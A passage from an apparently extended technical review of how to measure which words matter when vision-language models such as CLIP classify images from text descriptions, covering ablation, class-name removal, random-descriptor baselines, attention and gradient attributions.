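Later work has reduced the computation needed for the estimates. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) replace the least-squares fit with decision trees trained to predict the masked scores, then calculate the interactions exactly from the trees. On 200 MS COCO pairs, with 1,000 to 100,000 model runs, this gave better explanations than the original fit. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) converts existing single-token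 explanations into pairwise ones, and one conversion scored 0.86 to 0.89 for CLIP on the ImageNet test.

### Grouping words by grammar

CLIP-type models often split rare words into fragments, which are poor units for an explanation. BiomedCLIP, a version of CLIP for medical images, can break "saddle embolus", a type of blood clot, into "sad", "dle", "embol" and "us". *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (Rymarski, Rempała and colleagues, 2026) extends FIxLIP to remove such fragments together. A grammar parser identifies which words modify which, and the method treats a noun and its modifiers as one player. The paper compares this with using single fragments, whole words and noun phrases.

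On radiology captions of fewer than ten words, grouping by grammar scored 0.79 and fragments scored 0.73 in a deletion test like the one on MS COCO. The scores varied so much between captions (standard deviations of 0.41 and 0.34) that this difference is weak evidence of an improvement. On captions of more than 30 words, the fragments scored slightly higher. Rymarski and colleagues suggest that the fragments track the model's scattered attention to background noise and adverbs, which grouping deliberately leaves out. But if the model does react to those words, a faithful explanation should include them.

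Grouping more clearly helps by reducing the number of effects to estimate. It reduced the long captions to fewer than 15 units of text, while the version with fragments had more than 70 units, counting the image patches. With grouping, the fitted scores matched the model's much better after a penalty for the number of effects. The quality of the groups depends on the grammar program, which separated "breast" from "nodule" in one caption.

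In bird articles, this method would group "black" with "cap", because "black" modifies "cap". It wouldn't group "violet" with "purplish" if they were in different sentences, so finding words that can replace each other still requires a list of synonyms or a search.

### From one photograph to a class

Word sensitivity describes how a classifier performs on a whole class, whereas FIxLIP explains one image and one text. Suppose "black" raises the similarity between the bobolink's description and a photograph of a mostly black male, but lowers it for a photograph of a brown female. An explanation of either photograph alone would be misleading about how the word affects the class.

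One solution is to explain many bobolink photographs and average the results. If the text is the same each time, this average exactly equals the explanation of the average similarity. Covert and colleagues use this property of Shapley values, and Banzhaf values have it too. Averaging can hide opposite effects, though. If "black" adds 0.2 for males and subtracts 0.2 for females, and the photographs show equal numbers of each, its average effect is zero.

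A high average similarity also doesn't mean that the classifier can tell bobolinks from other birds, because the word "bird" may raise the score of every photograph in the test set. To correct for this, a researcher can explain the scores that photographs of other species get with the bobolink's description, then subtract each word's average effect on those scores from its average effect on the scores of bobolink photographs. A word that raises all the scores equally then gets zero.

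This doesn't work for PR-AUC, which depends on how all the images rank and so isn't an average of separate scores. Instead, the researcher has to explain PR-AUC itself. This means leaving the photographs whole, removing random sets of words from the description, calculating PR-AUC after each removal, and fitting the single and pairwise effects to the results. As in the 2015 procedure, each test needs only one run of the text network.

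## Removing class names and adjectives from the descriptions given to CLIP

The descriptions given to CLIP usually come from a language model rather than an encyclopedia. In a method called classification by description, which Menon and Vondrick published in 2022, the language model writes a few short descriptors for each class. CLIP scores the image against each descriptor and predicts the class with the highest average:

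score of image x for class c = (s(x, d₁) + s(x, d₂) + … + s(x, dₙ)) / n,

where d₁ to dₙ are the descriptors of class c and s is CLIP's similarity score.

Buettner and Kovashka (2023), in *Investigating the Role of Attribute Context in Vision-Language Models*, used GPT-3 to generate descriptors for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They gave it the question "What are useful features for distinguishing a lemur in a photo?" with a sample answer that included "long tail" and "large eyes", then asked the same question about each class. GPT-3 gave about five descriptors per class. They combined each descriptor with the class name in a phrase such as "a lemur which has a long tail".

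With invented similarities, a photograph of a bobolink might score like this:

| Descriptor | With "a bobolink which has …" | Descriptor | With "a bronzed cowbird which has …" |
|---|---|---|---|
| a black breast | 0.31 | red eyes | 0.26 |
| a pale yellow nape | 0.29 | glossy feathers | 0.28 |
| a thick bill | 0.27 | a long bill | 0.27 |
| Average | 0.29 | Average | 0.27 |

CLIP picks the bobolink, but all three phrases in the bobolink's list contain the word "bobolink", which might produce high scores whatever came after it. A user who sees the table may instead conclude that the black breast was the main reason. Removing the names or the descriptive words and measuring accuracy again can help separate the two explanations.

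### Adjectives and names

Buettner and Kovashka ran this test on ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs of the ImageNet classes. Besides the descriptor lists, they tried a single sentence per class, such as one describing a baseball as a round, stitched ball, typically white with red stitching. They edited the texts by deleting the adjectives, swapping them for random ones, or replacing every class name with "an object".

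Deleting or swapping the adjectives in the descriptor lists barely changed accuracy. The largest drop from changing adjectives was 4.1 percentage points, when random adjectives replaced the real ones in the single sentences. Replacing the class names lowered accuracy by up to 40.5 points. The descriptor lists contained 4,831 adjectives and roughly 5,300 mentions of a class name, and the single sentences contained 2,392 adjectives and 1,000 names, so the number of edits doesn't explain the gap.

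Swapping an adjective should lower accuracy more than deleting it, because a swap makes the description false. Yet accuracy fell little even after swaps, which suggests that the adjectives' meaning had little effect on CLIP's predictions. CLIP may still be able to use adjectives, but the class name may make them redundant. If CLIP already associates "baseball" with a white ball with red stitching, the adjectives add as little as "violet" does next to "purplish". Testing this would require removing the adjectives from descriptions that already lack the class name.

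### Editing one class or all of them

These tests differ from the 2015 procedure in two ways. Ba and colleagues changed one article and left those of the other species alone, whereas Buettner and Kovashka changed the text of every class at once. With accuracy as the measure, the two approaches can give opposite results. Suppose that a phrase without a name generally scores lower than one with a name:

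| Average similarity to a bobolink photograph | Both names present | Only "bobolink" removed | Both names removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bobolink's text | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Bronzed cowbird's text | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| CLIP's choice | bobolink | bronzed cowbird | bobolink |

Removing only "bobolink" makes CLIP fail because the cowbird's text still has the advantage of a name. The descriptors are enough once both names are removed. Editing all classes is therefore the fairer test of whether descriptions can replace names, but it can't show how much one class depends on its own name while the other classes keep theirs. PR-AUC could measure that, since it doesn't change when all of a class's scores fall by the same amount.

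An experiment in *VL-Taboo* (Vogel, Shvetsova and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with editing the classes' prompts unevenly. For each photograph, the researchers added properties recorded for that photograph to the true class's prompt, while the other classes' prompts contained only a name. This should have made the task easier, but accuracy fell slightly for OpenCLIP, an open copy of CLIP, and a lot for another model, FLAVA. The original CLIP improved only when few properties were added. Vogel and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to the true class's prompt being longer than the others.

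These tests also differ in that they remove a whole type of word at once. This avoids the problem of synonyms, because "violet" and "purplish" disappear together. But it gives a single number for all adjectives or all names, which doesn't show whether "red" mattered for one bird and "small" for none. An average over 1,000 classes can also hide classes for which the name lowered accuracy. Per-class results from the same runs would reveal these.

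### Birds, cars, flowers and food

Baron, Tankel and colleagues (2024), in *Real Classification by Description*, removed names from the descriptions in six datasets whose classes look alike. Their procedure has two steps:

1. A language model rewrites the description, replacing the class name with a broader term. "Rhinoceros auklet", for example, becomes "bird".
2. A program searches the result for variants of the name with different spacing or capital letters and replaces any that remain.

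They used two styles of description. The free-form style consists of full sentences that may cover several features, while each short description covers one feature of one part. The table gives the accuracy of a large CLIP model (ViT-L/14) on four of the datasets, in per cent:

| Dataset | Name only | Free-form, with name | Free-form, no name | Short, with name | Short, no name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
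| Birds (200 species) | 62.6 | 64.0 | 19.8 | 63.7 | 3.6 |
| Cars (196 models) | 72.1 | 74.3 | 12.1 | 72.9 | 7.6 |
| Flowers (102 types) | 72.3 | 74.0 | 24.4 | 75.8 | 5.6 |
| Food (101 dishes) | 78.7 | 85.4 | 65.0 | 84.7 | 40.4 |

For birds, adding a free-form description to the name raised accuracy by only 1.4 points, but the same description without the name reached 19.8%, compared with 0.5% from guessing. The interaction formula from the previous section gives 64.0 − 62.6 − 19.8 + 0.5 = −17.9 points, so the name already provides most of what the description could contribute. The Shapley values divide the total gain over guessing into about 53 points for the name and 10 for the description. Testing descriptions only with names therefore understates how informative they are, although the name is still much more useful.

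Food is the exception. CLIP kept most of its accuracy when dish names were removed from the descriptions, perhaps because the descriptions list ingredients, which are familiar objects with names of their own. Bird descriptions mostly list bills, wings and breasts, which every species has, so only the colours and shapes distinguish one species from another. A single feature is a poor way to identify a species because many birds share it, as with a black breast, and a short description doesn't combine it with a second feature such as a yellow nape.

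Removing a class name cleanly is hard. In Buettner and Kovashka's hockey puck example, the text without the name still mentions ice hockey. Such leftovers make the description look more useful than it is. The opposite error occurs when the name itself describes the class. Replacing "red-winged blackbird" with "bird" also deletes two colours and a body part, so some of the drop in accuracy comes from lost attributes.

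Leftover clues might also help explain a much higher result in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* (2023). Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues asked ChatGPT to describe classes in 45 words while posing as various people, removed the class names, and gave the descriptions to OpenCLIP. On the same car dataset, the descriptions ChatGPT wrote as a 20-year-old reached 54.9%, compared with 12.1% for Baron and colleagues' free-form style. The two studies used different CLIP models and descriptions, but a car description could also identify the manufacturer after the full model name is removed, so results without names are comparable only if the removal was equally thorough.

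### Is CLIP at fault, or the descriptions?

When accuracy collapses after class names are removed, CLIP may be unable to match the described features to images, or the descriptions may be wrong or too vague to distinguish the classes. There is evidence for both explanations.

Baron and colleagues tested how well CLIP recognises single features. For each bird species, they paired a correct description, such as "A bird with red wings", with five false ones that named other colours, shapes or sizes. CLIP chose the correct one just under a third of the time, while guessing would be right one time in six. GPT-4-vision, which can answer questions about images, got about three quarters right. Most of the correct descriptions therefore seem to match the photographs, and CLIP does badly even when it only has to choose between colours. However, the comparison may overstate GPT-4-vision's ability to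 see these features. GPT-4 wrote the descriptions, so the related GPT-4-vision could have recognised the species and recalled the same facts about it.

They also trained CLIP further on descriptions without names, covering 4,700 other classes from a larger version of ImageNet and excluding all classes in the six test datasets. With the same short descriptions as before, the large model's accuracy rose from 3.6% to 16.5% on birds and from 5.6% to 30.0% on flowers. The descriptions hadn't changed, so they must have contained information that the original CLIP failed to use. Part of the improvement may come from practice with texts that lack a name. Web captions usually name what a picture shows, so nameless descriptions may have been unlike the text the original model was trained on. Even after this training, accuracy stayed far below the accuracy with names.

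The quality of the descriptions also affects accuracy. In Salewski and colleagues' experiment, the same CLIP model classified birds roughly twice as accurately when ChatGPT wrote the descriptions as an ornithologist rather than as a car mechanic, and the reverse was true for cars. In *Zero-Shot Fine-Grained Image Classification Using Large Vision-Language Models*, Atabuzzaman, Zhang and Thomas (2025) found that published descriptors for birds, cars and other classes often mention features absent from the photographs.

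*Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* traces this to the language model that writes the descriptors, which is given only the class name and so describes a typical example. It describes strawberries as red, but a test set of sketches contains only colourless drawings of them. The drop from 59.5% to 15.5% mentioned earlier was for a language model's descriptors on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The CLIP model was smaller than Baron and colleagues', and the class name alone gave 55.3%.

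The researchers then kept the same pool of descriptors but reassigned them to classes by looking at images:

1. Compute CLIP's similarity between each training photograph and every descriptor in the pool.
2. Train a linear classifier that predicts the class from these similarities.
3. For each class, keep the five descriptors with the largest weights.
4. Classify test photographs by their average similarity to each class's five descriptors, without any names.

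This raised accuracy from 15.5% to 19.4%. A larger pool of descriptors, taken mostly from collections of attributes that describe photographs, gave 23.8%. The researchers conclude that the problem was how the descriptors were selected. They say the results rule out two other explanations, that CLIP cannot judge attributes without a class name and that the pool was poor.

Better selection from the same pool recovered only 3.9 of the 44 points lost, so something other than selection must explain most of the gap. The vocabulary also matters more than it appears from these numbers. When the researchers removed the five-attribute limit and used 16 labelled photographs per class for the selection, the larger pool reached 45.5%, but the language model's pool reached only 18.1%. As they acknowledge, five attributes that many classes share can't fully separate 1,000 classes.

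A control in the same paper gives reason for caution about the 45.5% as well. The researchers trained a linear classifier on each photograph's similarity to 1,024 random strings, and it reached 65.4% on ImageNet, compared with 71.1% for real attributes and 73.1% for CLIP's own image vectors. With enough labelled photographs, a classifier can learn to distinguish classes by how similar their images are to even meaningless text. High accuracy with selected attributes is therefore only partial evidence that CLIP understands what they mean.

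### Random words next to the name

The converse test keeps the class name and replaces the descriptors with nonsense. *Waffling around for Performance* (Roth, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tests this with a method called WaffleCLIP. It uses 30 random sequences of words or characters per class, in prompts such as "A photo of a waffle, which has jmhj, !J#m", and averages the scores as before.

| Text given to CLIP | Average accuracy on eight datasets |
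|---|---|
| Name only | 57.3% |
| Name and GPT-3 descriptors | 58.6% |
| Name and random words or characters | 58.6% |
| Name and the same randomly chosen GPT-3 descriptors for every class | 58.2% |
| Name and another class's GPT-3 descriptors | 55.0% |

If nonsense helps as much as real descriptors, the benefit probably comes from averaging. The wording of any single prompt shifts CLIP's representation of the class slightly. Averaging over many prompts partly cancels these shifts and keeps the class name, which all the prompts share. Descriptors beat the bare name by only 1.2 points, so their meaning could have contributed little.

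The last row of the table shows that CLIP doesn't ignore the descriptors. Giving a class the descriptors of another class lowered average accuracy by 3.5 points. The drop was almost 10 points on satellite images, but on birds, the dataset closest to the bobolink example, accuracy was 52.5% with either the right or the wrong descriptors. Where swapping lowered accuracy, the cause may have been nouns that give away the class, since Roth and colleagues note that descriptors often contain class-specific keywords.

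They also compared which photographs' classifications changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Real descriptors changed more predictions than random text did, even on datasets where random text had the higher accuracy. Equal accuracy therefore doesn't mean equal effects, since real descriptors introduced roughly as many errors as they corrected.

Adding a term for what all the classes in a dataset have in common worked better than adding detailed descriptors. Roth and colleagues used GPT-3 to generate these terms, which gave prompts such as "A photo of a breed: a boxer". The added term can help CLIP treat "boxer" as a dog and not an athlete, and it raised average accuracy to 59.0% without any descriptors. But on the bird dataset, "land use" and "food" worked slightly better than "bird", so the term's meaning can't be the whole explanation there.

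### The case for well-chosen descriptors

*Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?* (Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues, 2024) responds to WaffleCLIP with a design that limits the averaging effect. Only one prompt per class contains the class name, and all the other texts are descriptors without it, so random text can no longer help by producing many versions of the name. A weight controls how much the name counts relative to the average of the descriptors.

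Their method for choosing descriptors works as follows:

1. CLIP uses the names alone to shortlist the three most likely classes for a photograph.
2. For each class on the shortlist, a program looks for descriptors that match labelled photographs of this class better than those of the other two.
3. It keeps up to five per class, and CLIP chooses among the three classes using the name and these descriptors.

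The table shows the results in per cent, with the best weight for each dataset and method:

| Dataset | Name only | Name and GPT-3's own descriptors | Name and selected descriptors | Name and texts selected from a random pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 51.7 | 51.8 | 53.8 | 52.3 |
| Satellite images | 40.9 | 43.3 | 49.9 | 40.8 |
| Textures | 43.1 | 43.1 | 47.2 | 44.7 |
| Flowers | 62.8 | 63.0 | 66.4 | 66.1 |
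| ImageNet | 61.9 | 62.0 | 62.6 | 62.2 |

GPT-3's own descriptors hardly helped except on satellite images. Gains of 0.1 or 0.2 points mean little, because choosing the best weight for the name favours the descriptors, since a very large weight would reproduce the name-only result. Selected descriptors did better on all five datasets, and by 9 points on satellite images, so they carry information that the name doesn't.

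The random pool gave no gain on satellite images, so the improvement there depended on the content of the descriptors. On flowers it gave 3.3 of the 3.6 points gained, so most of the improvement could come from fitting texts to the labelled photographs, as in the experiment with random strings.

Ma and colleagues also set the weight of the class name to zero. Accuracy on birds was then 41.5% with selected descriptors and 3.5% with the language model's own assignments. However, the selected descriptors were only used to choose among three species that CLIP had already shortlisted by name, so a random pick would be right up to a third of the time. The comparison rows apparently had no shortlist, because randomly assigned descriptors scored 0.43%, about the same as guessing among all 200 species. The name alone, which scored 51.7%, is therefore a fairer comparison. The selected descriptors ranked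 the shortlist better than chance but less well than the name had.

The selection also needs labelled photographs, 29 per species for birds, so the classes are no longer unseen. A descriptor can separate three classes in CLIP's representation without being true. The five chosen for the eastern towhee, a black or brown bird with reddish-brown sides, included "greenish upperparts". Such a list may improve accuracy, but it isn't a reliable description of the bird.

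### How names hide the quality of descriptors

If good descriptors and random words give the same accuracy when placed next to a class name, accuracy is a poor way to compare descriptors. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) propose a measure that doesn't involve class names. They delete the names from all descriptors, pool the descriptors of all classes, and represent each photograph by its similarities to everything in the pool. They then check whether photographs that are close together in this representation are also close together according to DINOv2, an image network trained without text. For example, if four of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both representations, its score is 0.4. The final score is the average over all photographs.

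The tests covered two bird datasets and one of everyday objects. With names included, random descriptors reached accuracies comparable to those of real ones. Without names, the random sets had much lower alignment scores than GPT-style descriptors, so the names had hidden a real difference between meaningful and random text. Descriptors that a language model had revised over several rounds did as well as the GPT-style ones or better, and class names on their own scored highest.

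This measure combines all the descriptors into one pool, so exchanging the bobolink's list with the cowbird's wouldn't change the score. It tests whether a set of descriptors covers the visible differences between photographs, and a set could score well while describing every species wrongly. Accuracy without names does depend on which descriptors are assigned to which species, so the two measures complement each other.

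### Is a class unseen if CLIP has learned its name?

Vogel and colleagues counted how often class names occur in LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million image-caption pairs similar in size to CLIP's private training set. Most ImageNet names occur between 100 and 100,000 times, so for these classes, testing CLIP with descriptions that include the class name largely measures what it learned from captioned photographs.

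How often a name occurs doesn't alone determine how well it works. "Crane" occurs about 103,000 times, but OpenCLIP recognised none of the test images of that class, which Vogel and colleagues attribute to the word's several meanings. Removing the name might even help for such a class. "Jacamar", the name of a tropical bird with a distinctive appearance, occurs only 87 times, yet the model recognised 86% of the bird's images. It also recognised 90% of the images of the "black and gold garden spider", whose name occurs 82 times and partly describes the animal.

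Class names have a large effect in models trained on captions, but the same can't be assumed for classifiers that learn from class documents. The class name may be the best-trained part of the description in CLIP, whereas a name such as "tanager" could help the 2015 classifier only through related classes seen in training.

Removing the name brings the test closer to the original idea of zero-shot learning, but it doesn't make the class unseen. CLIP's image network may have learned to distinguish bobolinks from other black birds because their captions differed, and some of those captions may have mentioned the yellow nape. A description without the name can benefit from both. The test therefore measures whether CLIP can find the right images from a description when it may already have learned the class under another label. Accuracy could well be lower on a bird that never appeared in its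 training data.

*Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* tests CLIP on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs labeled with scientific names. CLIP reached only 3% accuracy with these names, and attributes selected from a few photographs per class raised it to 7.25%. Descriptions can therefore work better than a name CLIP hasn't learned, although both results are poor and CLIP may have seen many of the same species under their common names. A strict test would require a CLIP model trained without any photographs or captions of the test classes. An easier alternative is to use things that didn't exist when the model was trained, such as new car models, and compare CLIP's accuracy with and without their names.

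## Reading importance from learned weights and attention instead

Word ablation runs the text network again for every word and needs labelled photographs of the unseen class to measure performance. Researchers who study document-based classifiers have more often ranked words by numbers inside the trained model, such as a word's learned weight or the attention it receives. A third option is the gradient, which measures how fast the score changes with a word's input value. All three take little computation, and some need no photographs of the class. But a word can rank high on any of them even if the classifier would perform just as well without it.

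### Learned weights

In *Less is more*, Qiao and colleagues represented each Wikipedia article by a list of ones and zeros, with a 1 for every vocabulary word that occurs in it. Their model is linear. Each word j has a list of learned numbers, c_j, which forms one column of a matrix. A second matrix turns an image x into a list h(x) of the same length, and

score of image x = the sum of c_j · h(x) over all words j in the article.

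Training pushes the score towards 1 for the right class and towards 0 for the others. It also adds a penalty proportional to ‖c₁‖ + ‖c₂‖ + …, the sum of the column lengths, known as the l2,1 norm. Because the lengths aren't squared, shortening a small column by 0.1 reduces the penalty as much as shortening a large one by the same amount, so the columns of unhelpful words shrink towards zero. A squared penalty puts little pressure on columns that are already short. When the researchers tried one, large weights spread over more words. They measured each word's importance by the length of its column.

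The paper lists the top words for 15 of the 40 seen mammals in a standard animal dataset. Most describe body parts, habitat, behaviour or the type of animal. The antelope's list starts with "antler" and includes "ruminant", which isn't a visible property but connects the antelope with deer. Antelopes have horns rather than antlers, so "antler" probably comes from a sentence that contrasts them with deer, and a list of ones and zeros can't record that contrast.

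Other top words are harder to justify, such as "belong" for whales and dolphins and "general" for rodents. Qiao and colleagues suspect that people with similar backgrounds edited the articles on similar animals and favoured the same words. The model cannot discount such habits because its only information about a word is which articles contain it. If "belong" occurs in the whale articles and few others, it separates whales from other animals as well as "flipper" does. With 3,506 words and only 40 training articles, many words must occur in nearly the same articles.

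The penalty set only 702 of the 3,506 word columns to exactly zero for animals, and 949 of the 6,815 for birds. Deleting the words with low weights made the results worse, although the paper gives no figures. Many small contributions can evidently add up, so a low weight doesn't show that a word is unnecessary.

A column's length also ignores its direction. Suppose one word has the column (3, 4), with length 5, and another has (2, 0), with length 2. For an image with h(x) = (0.8, −0.6), deleting the first word changes the score by 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 0, while deleting the second lowers it by 1.6. Ranking words by length would put the first word higher, even though it has no effect on this image's score. The first word must matter for some other images, because the length summarizes what the model learned from all the seen classes together. Ablation instead measures a word's effect on one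 class and its photographs.

Because each word has one weight, the model has a single ranking, and the list for each class should show the words in its article in that order. The published lists don't quite fit this, since "woodland" comes before "fight" for the antelope but after it for the deer. The paper describes the lists as sorted by average weight within each class but doesn't explain what was averaged.

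Learned weights have two advantages over ablation. They require no photographs of unseen classes, and they can reveal a word that the model learned to use but whose removal has no effect because a synonym remains. However, the vocabulary came only from the seen articles, so a word that occurs only in the bobolink's article has no weight.

### Attention between photographs and words

*I2DFormer* (Naeem, Xian and colleagues, 2022) replaced word counts with a network that processes the article as a sequence, and it uses attention in two places.

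The first is in the text network, which condenses an article of about 400 words into one list of numbers. A summary position collects information from the words, and its attention weights determine how much it takes from each. The score is the dot product of this summary and a summary of the photograph.

The second place links the photograph to the text. The image network divides the photograph into square patches, and the model calculates a relevance number for each patch and word. The softmax function then turns each patch's numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. If three words have relevance 2, 1 and 0 for a patch that shows a wing, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model uses these weights to average the word representations and calculates a second score from the result.

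Training uses both scores. Adding the patch-to-word part raised accuracy on unseen classes from 69.4% to 76.4% for animals, from 37.2% to 45.4% for birds, and from 37.2% to 40.0% for flowers. But the trained model uses only the first score to classify a photograph. Naeem and colleagues calculate the patch-to-word weights separately when someone wants an explanation, so the weights play no part in the decision they are meant to explain. They can still show which part of a photograph the model matches with "hooves", which ablation can't do.

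The paper also lists the eight words that the text network attends to most for each of twelve unseen classes. This network's attention does affect the prediction. The list for the blue whale includes "enormous", "greyish" and "polar", and the list for the Cape May warbler includes "yellowish", "olive" and "tiger stripes". Nearly all the lists contain a word from the class's name. Some words can't describe anything in a photograph, such as "Bolivia" and "Nicaragua" for the green violetear, a hummingbird.

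"Ruby-crowned" appears for two warblers, and Naeem and colleagues cite it as an attribute the two birds share, but neither has a red crown. The word probably comes from a comparison with the ruby-crowned kinglet, another small bird. It could still help the classifier, as "tanager" could in the 2015 study, but the attention weight alone doesn't show whether it does.

### Training attention to favour visual words

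*MADS* adds a "focus loss" that rewards the model for attending to visual words. A word counts as visual if it appears in the labels of either of two large image-recognition resources, which cover objects, parts, colours and habitats. For each word, the loss takes the highest attention weight the word receives and pushes it towards 1 if the word is visual and towards 0 if it isn't. The model can't fully meet these targets, because each set of weights adds up to 1 across a paragraph of about 150 words. The loss therefore mainly shifts attention from non-visual words to visual ones.

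The researchers also tried the simpler idea of deleting every non-visual word. The table shows the accuracy on unseen classes when the seen classes are candidates too:

| Version | Unseen birds | Unseen flowers |
|---|---|---|
| Full text, attention pushed towards visual words | 47.9% | 52.0% |
| Full text, no focus loss | 45.3% | 45.1% |
| Full text, attention pushed towards non-visual words | 44.2% | 39.4% |
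| Non-visual words deleted | 42.1% | 44.1% |

For birds, deleting the non-visual words hurt performance more than directing attention towards them. *MADS* attributes this to the context these words give the visual ones. That is plausible for a network that reads words in order, since "darker than" and "without" change what a colour word means. The label lists may also lack some useful bird terms. The paper doesn't state whether the researchers retrained the model on the shortened texts. If they did, the result reflects the information in the texts rather than one fixed classifier's reliance on it.

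The focus loss also makes attention lists harder to interpret. The top words for the mockingbird included "chase" and "intruder" before the researchers added the loss, and "patch" and "thin" afterwards. The new list looks more sensible, but the training rewarded the model for producing such a list. The higher accuracy suggests that the loss helped overall, but it doesn't show that "thin" in particular affects how the model recognises mockingbirds.

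### Does attention explain a prediction?

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared attention with single-word removal in networks that classify texts such as film reviews and medical notes. For each text, they ranked the words by attention and by how much the output changed when each word was removed. They then compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

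The average τ was between 0.05 and 0.44, depending on the dataset and class. For film reviews it was about 0.3, so the rankings agreed on roughly 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Gradients matched the removal results better, with a τ more than 0.2 higher on average.

Attention also did much better in a simpler network that processes each word separately before averaging, with a τ about 0.375 higher. A likely reason is that the main network reads words in sequence, so its representation at the position of "waste" already includes information from neighbouring words. Attention to that position therefore isn't the same as reliance on the word itself. The text network in *I2DFormer* also mixes information between positions, so the same problem could arise there.

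Jain and Wallace also argued that very different attention weights can give the same prediction. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste". Jain and Wallace found other weights that highlighted "was" and left the output at 0.01, and they concluded that neither word could be singled out as the reason for the prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, reject this second argument because the alternative weights were inserted by hand into an already trained network, one text at a time, and no trained model had produced them. They add that attention can provide one valid explanation without being the only one. On two news datasets, giving every word equal attention hardly changed performance, so those datasets can't show whether attention explains a model's predictions.

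They also tested whether attention weights are useful outside the network that produced them. They trained a simple network that processes each word separately, and fixed how much each word counted. On film reviews, its F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) was 0.905 with the original network's attention weights, 0.863 with equal weights, and only 0.700 with weights from a model trained to give similar predictions but different attention. The original weights therefore contain information about which words are useful for the task.

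But Wiegreffe and Pinter accept the first argument and call those experiments convincing, so both sides agree that attention was a poor guide to what happens when a word is removed. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, changed the attention weights themselves and similarly concluded that attention predicts importance only "noisily".

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that most of this debate concerned networks with a single attention step. Transformers, which *I2DFormer* and CLIP use, have many attention heads, each with its own weights. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) explains why these weights can mislead even within one layer. A word adds to the output its attention weight multiplied by a list of numbers called its value vector. Suppose one word has weight 0.8 and value 0.1, and another has weight 0.2 and value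 2. They add 0.08 and 0.4, so the second word supplies 83% of the output with only 20% of the attention. The direction of the value vector also matters, since one word's contribution can cancel another's.

They tested this on four language models by removing the top-ranked words and measuring how much worse the models predicted text. Attention alone gave the least reliable ranking. Including the size of the value vectors improved the ranking, and including their direction improved it further. The comparison left out certain words, often the first in a text, that receive heavy attention but add very little.

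Attention can still help to predict the effect of removal if ablation is used to calibrate it. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, learned one coefficient for each attention head:

1. Take 2,000 example texts and run the language model on each with 32 random selections of words removed.
2. Record how the probability of the model's original answer changes.
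3. Find the coefficients for which the weighted sum of the heads' attention best predicts these changes.
4. For a new text, apply the same coefficients to its attention weights, with no further removals.

Simply averaging the attention heads worked well for one model and badly for another, but a learned combination of the heads was about as accurate as repeatedly removing words from each new text. The learned combination gives each word a single score, so it can't represent how words depend on each other.

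To apply this approach to class documents, a researcher could learn the coefficients by removing words from the articles of seen classes, which have labelled photographs. The researcher could then use those coefficients to estimate word importance for a bird that nobody has photographed. The estimates would be reliable only if the attention heads behave similarly on new articles.

### Gradients as estimates of ablation

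The gradient of a score s with respect to a word's tf-idf entry t_j, written ∂s/∂t_j, is the rate at which the score changes as the entry changes. Multiplying it by the entry estimates what happens when the entry falls to zero:

drop in score from deleting word j ≈ t_j × ∂s/∂t_j.

For a linear model, the gradient estimate exactly matches the effect of deleting the word, as *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves. In other networks, the two can differ because the slope can change as the word's input is reduced to zero. *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2020) expresses the difference using a series. The gradient estimate keeps only the first term, while deleting the word also includes the higher-order terms for that word.

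The 2015 bird classifier is a good case for seeing when the estimate fails, because its only bends come from replacing negative numbers with zero. Take the bobolink entries from before, 1.2 for "black" and 3.4 for "rice", and a hidden unit that outputs

max(0, 0.5 × black + 0.5 × rice − 1).

With both words present, the output is 0.6 + 1.7 − 1 = 1.3.

| Word deleted | New output | Actual drop | Gradient estimate |
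|---|---|---|---|
| black | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 |
| rice | 0 | 1.3 | 3.4 × 0.5 = 1.7 |

The estimate is exact for "black" because the unit stays active when that word is deleted. Deleting "rice" switches the unit off, so the output falls by less than the estimate. Deleting a word with a large tf-idf entry is more likely to switch units on or off, so the estimate is least reliable for rare words such as "variable".

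The estimate can also miss an important word. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the example of 1 − e⁻⁵ˣ, which rises steeply and then levels off. At x = 1, setting the input to zero lowers the output by 0.993, but the gradient is only 0.034. A bird classifier could behave this way if a word's effect had already levelled off.

One backward pass through the text network gives the gradient for every word, which can be used to estimate how each deletion would change the average score of the bobolink photographs. Estimating the change in PR-AUC is harder because PR-AUC changes only when two images swap places in the ranking, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A researcher would have to estimate each image's new score and rank the images again. For the 2015 classifier, this takes 50 backward passes, one for each entry of w, while ablating an article of 200 distinct words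 takes about 200 forward passes. The full ablation takes less than a second, so there is little reason to use the estimate instead.

Gradients are more useful for words that aren't in the article. "Crimson" has an entry of 0 for the bobolink, so ablation can't test it. Its gradient can still be large, which would mean adding the word would change the score.

In CLIP, each word is input as an embedding, and multiplying the embedding by its gradient estimates the effect of replacing it with zeros. Zeroing the embedding differs from deleting the word, so a gradient ranking can disagree with ablation even when the estimate is accurate.

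### Testing a ranking by removing words

Ablation can check any of these rankings. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the "top-k drop", the fall in the log-probability of the model's answer after removing the k highest-ranked parts of the text. For a class document, the researcher would remove the top five words together, measure the drop in PR-AUC, and compare it with the drops for random sets of five words from the same article.

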